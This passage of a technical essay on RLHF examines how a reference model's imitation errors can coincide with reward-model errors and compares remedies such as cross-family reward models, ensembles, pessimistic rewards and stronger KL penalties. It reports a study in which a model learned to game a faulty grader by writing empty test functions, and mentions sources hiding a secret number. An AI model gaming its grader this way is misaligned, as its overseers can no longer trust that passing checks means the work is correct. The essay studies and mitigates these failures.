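The blind result supports the idea that familiar wording drives self-preference, since all the sentences came from the same pool. It also counts against the broader idea that judges reward whatever they would probably have produced themselves. The models' selections were distinct enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Each model was therefore more likely than the others to produce its own kind of selection. If the broader idea were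 right, the judges should have favoured their own selections, but on average they did not.

This distinction matters for the formula because log π₀ depends on both a response's content and its wording. If judges reward only familiar wording, optimization will make the policy's style more uniform but won't necessarily make it repeat false claims that the imitator assigns high probability. One experiment with story ideas cannot establish that judges reward only wording in factual answers, where a common misconception may also read more naturally than the truth.

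The cause of self-preference also determines which pairs of models are risky. A general preference for low perplexity would favour any imitator that writes predictable text, even one from another company. Shared misunderstandings would mainly affect models that make the same mistakes. Recognition would matter only when the judge and the imitator are versions of the same model, or similar enough for the judge to confuse them. The studies provide some evidence for all three causes, but only Wataoka and colleagues measured how scores change with perplexity regardless of who wrote the text. Finding self-preference at matched perplexity shows that familiarity does not fully explain it, but does not show that c is zero.

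### From prompted judges to trained reward models

Results for prompted judges apply most directly when such a judge supplies the reward, as it did for the general chat prompts in Olmo 3's training. A trained reward model, by contrast, has learned to judge from comparisons, which could teach it to ignore likelihood or, if the labellers have a typicality bias, to favour likely text.

Search engines offer a parallel, since they often use a pretrained language model that has been trained further to score a document's relevance to a query. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) finds that such models give higher relevance scores to documents with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds likely. The paper uses instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating cause from correlation, and concludes that low perplexity itself raises the score. It attributes this to an overlap between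 training to predict text and training to score relevance, in which changes that improve prediction also tend to raise relevance scores. So training a model to score text does not necessarily remove its preference for likely text.

Reward models also seem to slightly favor responses from models in their own family. Malik and colleagues had reward models with different backbones rank the same sets of responses. Those built on Llama, for example, ranked Llama's responses higher than the others did. Since all of them ranked the same responses, differences in quality cannot explain the gap.

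Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of the formula in *One Bias After Another*. They scored 4,800 responses with five public reward models and calculated how likely each response was under ten language models. They then subtracted the median log-likelihood under the other nine language models from each model's own log-likelihood, to separate text that is unusually likely under one model from text that is likely under all of them. Finally, they correlated these differences with the rewards.

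This subtraction cancels log τ, which every model's log-likelihood contains, and leaves one model's imitation error minus the median error of the others. Fein and colleagues do not discuss this, but it means the correlation concerns δ more directly than Zhang and colleagues' estimate does. However, the subtraction also cancels any error that all ten models share.

For every reward model, the absolute correlation averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 across the ten language models. Each reward model also had correlations with some individual language models of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value, either positive or negative. A reward model may thus reward the peculiarities of one imitator and penalize those of another. If the relative likelihood and the learned reward are jointly normal under the imitator, optimizing a policy until its learned reward rises by two standard deviations would raise the relative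 likelihood by 0.2 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.1, and by 0.8 at a correlation of 0.4.

These figures are only a rough guide to coincident errors. Fein and colleagues correlated likelihood with the reward itself, not with the reward error, so a positive correlation might mean only that text a language model finds likely tends to be good. They also pooled responses to different prompts, while optimization depends on differences between responses to the same prompt.

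Even a weak preference for likely text could decide the outcome when many answers are equally good. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models tend to give substantially different scores to responses that people rate about equally. It attributes this to a lack of training in recognizing that a question can have several good answers. The paper does not establish that the higher scores go to likelier text, but if they do, training would favour the answer that the imitator already gives most often.

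## What reduces the harm when errors coincide?

A developer who suspects coincident errors can try to make the two models err on different outputs, shrink the reward error, strengthen the KL penalty or repair the imitator. The verse example gives a rough idea of how much each change helps. In that example, people answer in verse one time in a million, the imitator does so one time in a thousand, the reward model overrates verse by 5 points, and β is 1.

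| Change | Share of answers in verse after optimization |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Double β | 1.2% |
| Halve the reward error, to 2.5 points | 1.2% |
| Halve δ, so that the imitator gives verse 32 times too often instead of 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Move the reward error to another rare kind of response | 0.1% |
| Remove the imitator's excess | 0.015% |

Doubling β and halving the reward error e have the same effect on verse, because only the ratio e/β matters. But doubling β also weakens the influence of everything the reward model gets right. Most published remedies change the reward model, and most rely on disagreement between models or between a model and its data, so they tend to miss errors that all the models and labellers share.

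### A reward model from another family

Giving the reward model a different backbone is the most direct way to make its errors differ from the imitator's. Much of the recent evidence comes from verifiers, language models that researchers prompt to judge whether a solution is correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, from sudoku to general knowledge. They calculated how much a solver's accuracy would rise if it kept trying until a verifier accepted its solution. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. Then 87% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 27 percentage points. If the verifier instead accepts 40% of wrong solutions, the gain falls to 17 points.

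Gains were largest when the solver and verifier came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own work. Better solvers accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

Shared blind spots may not be the only reason a second check found little. Qwen3 models had already checked their work while solving in 96% of outputs, and DeepSeek models in 73%, so few errors were left to find. But even between model families, the verifier accepted more wrong solutions when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Developers should therefore compare the models' outputs instead of assuming that models from different companies are different enough.

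Verification helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking the answer to a factual question takes much the same knowledge as giving it, so a reward model from another model family may help least with errors such as invented citations.

Lu and colleagues used verifiers to filter answers, not to train a policy. In training, it can do harm if the policy and the reward model come from different starting models. Malik and colleagues trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine benchmarks, and reward models with moderate to high accuracy generally raised it to about 60. But when the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, the policy often failed to improve, even if the reward model was among the most accurate.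 Weakening the KL penalty did not remove the gap.

This result is only weak evidence against using a different backbone, because it mostly concerns differences in later training rather than pretraining. Malik and colleagues' example is a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same pretrained Llama network as the Tulu policy. They also tested only reward models that split text into the same tokens as the policy.

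The mismatched reward models also seem to have judged the imitator's own responses well enough. When reward models were used only to pick the best of 16 responses, their accuracy correlated with the results at 0.87 across 113 reward models. The problems appeared when training moved the policy away from its starting point. Performance also fell when the reward model had been trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. A developer who wants a different backbone could follow the same advice and train that backbone on comparisons of the policy's own responses.

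### Several reward models at once

A developer can train several reward models and use the lowest score they give each response, instead of choosing one backbone. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed changed only the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The researchers used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true reward and, in some experiments, reversed 25% of the labels.

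When the labels were noisy, choosing the response with the highest average score across several reward models still led to overoptimization. Ranking responses by their lowest score avoided it, even with 12,500 responses to choose from. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models from the average also avoided it. In reinforcement learning, both methods also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

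Using the lowest score from several reward models is safe as long as at least one of them does not overrate the response. If four of five models overrate verse by 5 points and the fifth is right, the average score is 4 points too high. A policy optimized against the average then produces verse 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a policy optimized against the lowest score. But if all five models overrate verse by 4 to 6 points, the lowest score is still 4 points too high. Penalizing disagreement would also do little in that case, because the models nearly agree.

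Varying the seed can reveal errors that arise by chance in fine-tuning, but not errors from the labellers or the backbone. Varying the pretraining run adds some diversity, though the ensembles Eisenstein and colleagues built still rewarded lists too much.

A correlation between evaluators also limits what larger ensembles can achieve. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine language-model judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally useful is about

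k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ).

The nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or 2.6, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When evaluators have similar origins, their unanimous approval is therefore weak evidence that a response is good.

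### Labels for the responses that matter

None of these methods adds information about true reward. A developer can get more of that information by asking people to label the policy's current responses. In the verse example, 30,000 comparisons between the imitator's responses would include about 60 that pair verse with an ordinary answer. Once the optimized policy gives verse 13% of the time, 1,000 new comparisons between its responses would include about 225 such pairs.

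New labels are slow and expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting the old ones. Each comparison gets the weight

[π(y_w)/π₀(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π₀(y_l)],

where π is the current policy, and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses. A developer can calculate this exactly, since both models assign probabilities to both responses. A comparison between verse and an ordinary answer would get a weight of about 113, and one between two ordinary answers a weight of 0.76. The 60 comparisons involving verse would then account for 23% of the total weight, up from 0.2%.

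The drawback is that a few labels, including any mistaken ones, now have a large influence. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight doubled, keeping the bound the same would take about four times as many comparisons. Raising the weights to a power below one reduces the noise but introduces some bias. With a power of one half, for example, a weight of 113 becomes 10.6.

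In principle, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain it at intervals, without new labels, and report better results than standard RLHF on summarization and chatbot tasks.

Reweighting is easier when the imitator produces too much of something, because the comparisons are then more likely to include examples of it. If the imitator wrote verse only once in a million responses, the original 30,000 comparisons would probably contain none, and no weighting could make up for that. But reweighting cannot correct the labellers' own mistakes. New labels help with those only if they come from people who judge differently, such as experts with time to check the facts.

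### Scores that assume the worst

Another approach lowers scores that the data do not firmly support. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, take a trained reward model and adjust it to minimize

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) + λ·L(r).

V_r(π) is the average score that reward model r gives to policy π. The policy π_r picks the response that r scores highest from several samples, and π_ref is a reference policy, usually one that imitates the responses in the dataset. L(r) is the total loss on the human comparisons, and λ sets how much that loss counts. (Xu and colleagues call this weight β, but it is not the strength of a KL penalty.)

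The first two terms push a response's score down in proportion to how much more often π_r gives it than the reference does. Each comparison can push the score back up with a force of at most λ. If λ is 0.01 and π_r gives a response 90 percentage points more often than the reference does, the downward force is 0.9, so a single lucky comparison cannot hold the score up. A thousand mistaken comparisons could, because their combined force can reach 10. Pessimism therefore corrects errors caused by too little data, but not errors that labellers make consistently.

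On a summarization task, this adjustment raised the selected summaries' win rate against human ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning against the adjusted reward model also worked well without a KL penalty, even though the policy moved far from the data. Xu and colleagues prove that selection with their reward model does about as well as selection with any other reward model, provided the dataset covers the policy that the other model would produce.

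The method does not remove an imitator's existing faults if the imitator is the reference. Suppose the imitator gives a bad response 20% of the time, while people give it 2% of the time. If selection leaves the imitator's share at 20%, nothing pushes the response's score down.

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) start from a similar worst-case objective with a KL penalty. They prove it equivalent to direct preference optimization with an added supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate chosen text. In their smallest example, the only comparison prefers response a to response b, and a third response, c, is worthless. Direct preference optimization rules out b but may divide the probability between a and c in any way. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred response makes the policy always choose a.

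The text used for this supervised loss affects the imitation error. Liu and colleagues suggest using the preferred responses from the comparisons or the initial model's own responses. In a standard pipeline, both come largely from the imitator, so the extra loss would tend to preserve what the imitator overweights. Fresh human demonstrations would instead pull the policy towards τ, but the theory requires the comparisons to cover the chosen text well, and they might not cover the demonstrations well enough.

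### A stronger KL penalty

Strengthening the penalty requires no new data or models, but it can prevent useful learning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. It accepted any answer that defined its own test function, as long as the function ran without an error, so an empty test function earned full marks. The table shows averages over four system prompts, one of which forbade this trick.

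| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| With a KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| With a KL penalty only under the default prompt | 44.2% | less than 0.1% |

The ordinary penalty eliminated reward hacking, but it also removed most of the improvement in accuracy. The effect on hacking is much clearer than the effect on accuracy, which varied by several points between runs.

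In the last row, Zhao and colleagues trained the model with a prompt describing an expert programmer, but penalized only changes in its responses without a system prompt. Their explanation is that a model's default behaviour influences its behaviour in every context. Preserving the default may therefore discourage the trick before training can reinforce it, while still letting the model improve at programming.

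The experiment was a favourable case for a KL penalty. The untrained model never used the trick in the tests, so the imitator contributed little or nothing to the problem, and the flaw was in a fixed program, not in a learned reward model that might share the imitator's errors. When the imitator already produces a response too often, no penalty can push it below the imitator's own rate. In the verse example, even at a β of 10, where the reward model has little influence on any answer, verse still makes up 0.16% of answers, about 1,600 times the human rate.

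### An imitator that never overweights

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that a KL limit is at least as strict as it would be with the real demonstrators. They use a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), in which the imitator is designed to underestimate the probability of every action and, with the remaining probability, requests help from a demonstrator.

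Like the ideal imitator described earlier, this one weighs programs that might describe the demonstrators. Instead of averaging all their predictions, it keeps a set of plausible programs. It ranks the programs by weight and keeps a program if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that program and all those ranked above it. The imitator then uses the lowest probability that any program in the set gives to an action:

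π₀(a|h) = min ν(a|h), over all programs ν in the set.

If the programs disagree, these probabilities sum to less than one. The shortfall is the probability of asking for help.

Suppose the set includes the program that describes the demonstrators exactly. The minimum can then never exceed the demonstrators' own probability, so δ ≤ 0 for every action. No overweighted response remains for a reward error to amplify. Theorem 3 states that if α is less than ε times the true program's prior weight, the set always contains that program with probability at least 1 − ε. Theorem 4 follows from the identity in the section on simplicity,

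KL(π‖τ) = KL(π‖π₀) + E_π[δ].

The last term cannot be positive, so a policy within any KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrators. This avoids the problem in Theorem 1, where simple misbehaviour adds little KL divergence from the ordinary Bayesian imitator.

In the verse example, suppose two equally plausible programs remain. One produces verse once in a million times, as people do, and the other once in a thousand. An imitator that averages them produces verse 0.05% of the time, and optimization at β = 1 raises this to 7%. A pessimistic imitator produces verse once in a million times and asks for help about 0.1% of the time. Optimization raises its rate of verse to only 0.015%. The reward error is still 5 points, so it could cause harm by itself if β were much smaller.

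### Conditions and costs

The guarantee applies to a fixed KL budget. It changes if a developer instead uses an ordinary KL penalty and requires the policy to answer every time. Multiplying all the imitator's probabilities by the same number would then leave the optimized policy unchanged. If the probabilities sum to 0.5, for instance, scaling them to sum to one doubles each of them, and δ can be as high as log 2. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by letting the optimized policy decline to act.

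Theorem 4 also assumes that the true program stays in the set while the optimizer acts. Theorem 3 ensures this only when the data come from the demonstrators. In the earlier example, program A describes the demonstrators, and program B is 20 bits longer and always takes action X after event E. If these are the only programs and α is 0.0099, the set initially contains only A, and each X adds a penalty of 6.9 nats. If the imitator then treats the optimizer's actions as new demonstrations, B has about 950 times A's weight after three X's, and A drops out of the set. Later X's add no penalty, so the total for 100 X's is 21 nats instead of 691. The imitator must therefore learn only from actions that people chose.

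A smaller α protects better but leads to more requests for help. If α were below about one millionth, the set would include B from the start. After event E, the imitator would give X a probability of 0.1% and every other action zero, because B never takes any other action. It would ask for help the remaining 99.9% of the time. In practice α might have to be far smaller, because it must be below the true program's prior weight. If describing the demonstrators took 1,000 bits, the set would have to include variants like B with up to about 1,000 bits of extra instructions.

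The imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the results over all time, the sum is finite. But the decline could be slow. For example, a probability of t^(−0.34) at step t would meet this condition, yet the imitator would still ask 0.9% of the time after a million steps.

Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues describe finding a practical approximation as an open problem. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far a system can surpass people.

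Long responses would be a problem for an ensemble too. If its members disagree on 1% of the probability at each token, the chance of completing a 200-token answer without asking for help is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

### Sampling where several models agree

The closest practical relative of the pessimistic imitator may be consensus sampling, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed to limit the influence of unsafe models. The algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws a response from it. It accepts the response with probability

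(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

where each model supplies the probability it gives to that response, and s is the number of models that the developer assumes are safe. If the algorithm rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer.

For any set of bad responses, the chance of returning one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. With s = 1, the chance of returning a given response in a single round is exactly the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, as in the pessimistic imitator. If one of the models matched the demonstrators perfectly, δ could not exceed log R.

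More attempts mean fewer refusals but a weaker safety guarantee. Kalai and colleagues give an example with three models, two of them safe, whose distributions overlap by 20%. The chance of no answer after R attempts is then at most 0.9^R. With 20 attempts this limit is about 12%, but the bound on risk is 20 times the safe models' average risk.

Two language models may overlap much less than that on long responses, even if both are harmless, because there are so many ways to word an answer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better for yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. In a test with 30 image prompts, the method never returned an image from a source that hid a secret number, and with four attempts per prompt it always gave an answer. But the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely.

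*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that flips a coin after the last failed attempt to decide whether to return one of the rejected responses. This reduces refusals, but the models have often disagreed about a rejected response, and asking for help would be most useful when they disagree.

Consensus sampling also fails when every model makes the same mistake. If three imitators with the same backbone, trained on the same demonstrations, all respond in verse one time in a thousand, their consensus will too. The pessimistic imitator avoids this only because, in theory, its set contains the true program.

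### Measuring the overlap in a real system

A developer can choose better among these remedies after estimating how the two errors are related. The following procedure combines standard statistical methods with the identities from earlier sections, but it is not an established protocol.

The simplest way to estimate Cov_τ(π₀/τ, e) does not require δ, because the covariance equals the reward model's average error on the imitator's responses minus its average error on human responses. For each prompt, the developer collects one new human response and one imitator response, and calculates how much higher the reward model scores the imitator's response. New judges then compare the two responses. If the reward model scores the imitator's responses 0.8 points higher on average, but the judges have no overall preference, the covariance is roughly 0.8.

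This estimate can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the difference between learned and true score gaps has a standard deviation of 2, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.06. The covariance in the verse example is only 0.005, which is too small to detect with that standard error. The developer should therefore also run a trial optimization and examine its output. A sample of 100 responses from the optimized policy would include about 13 in verse, and the reward model's average error across all 100 would be 0.65.

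To find out whether the imitator overweights those responses, the developer can train a classifier to distinguish human text from the imitator's. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier gives a response the probability p = π₀/(π₀ + τ) of coming from the imitator. Then

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(π₀/τ) = δ.

If the classifier assigns a response an 80% probability of coming from the imitator, the estimated δ is log 4, or about 1.4. The human responses must be new, since the imitator may have memorized the demonstrations it was trained on.

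A classifier can also be trained to distinguish human text from the optimized policy's output, which contains more of the suspicious responses. The classifier then estimates log π̂/τ. Subtracting log π̂/π₀, which can be computed from the two models, leaves δ. For verse, an ideal classifier would give δ = 11.8 − 4.9 = 6.9. A classifier trained on real data could not establish a value that high. If 10,000 human responses include no verse, the developer can be 95% confident only that people give it less than 0.03% of the time. The imitator gives it 0.1% of the time, so at that confidence level δ is at least 1.2.

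The classifier should use a different backbone from the imitator if possible. If the imitator's backbone cannot distinguish real citations from invented ones, a classifier built on the same backbone will probably miss the difference too and give both a δ near zero.

The developer can then ask people to label the responses with the highest estimated δ, those with the highest learned reward, and a random sample of the rest. Labelling all three groups lets the developer estimate the covariance for the whole distribution, if they weight each label to account for how they chose the response. Random label noise that is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes does not bias the covariance, but it does lower the correlation. Reporting how often both errors are large is also useful, because errors can coincide even when their covariance is zero.

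It would be much cheaper to replace the human judges with a second reward model trained on the same comparisons. But if that evaluator has its own error e′, the measured error is

r̂ − (r* + e′) = e − e′,

and the estimated covariance is Cov(δ, e) − Cov(δ, e′). Whatever the two reward models have in common disappears. Suppose the evaluator overrates verse by 4 points and the reward model overrates it by 5. The measured error is only 1 point, from which the developer would expect verse in 0.3% of answers instead of 13%. Human judges who share the original labellers' misconceptions would hide errors in the same way. For claims that someone can check, such as the year a bridge opened, the judges should therefore look up the answer instead of relying on their impression of the response.
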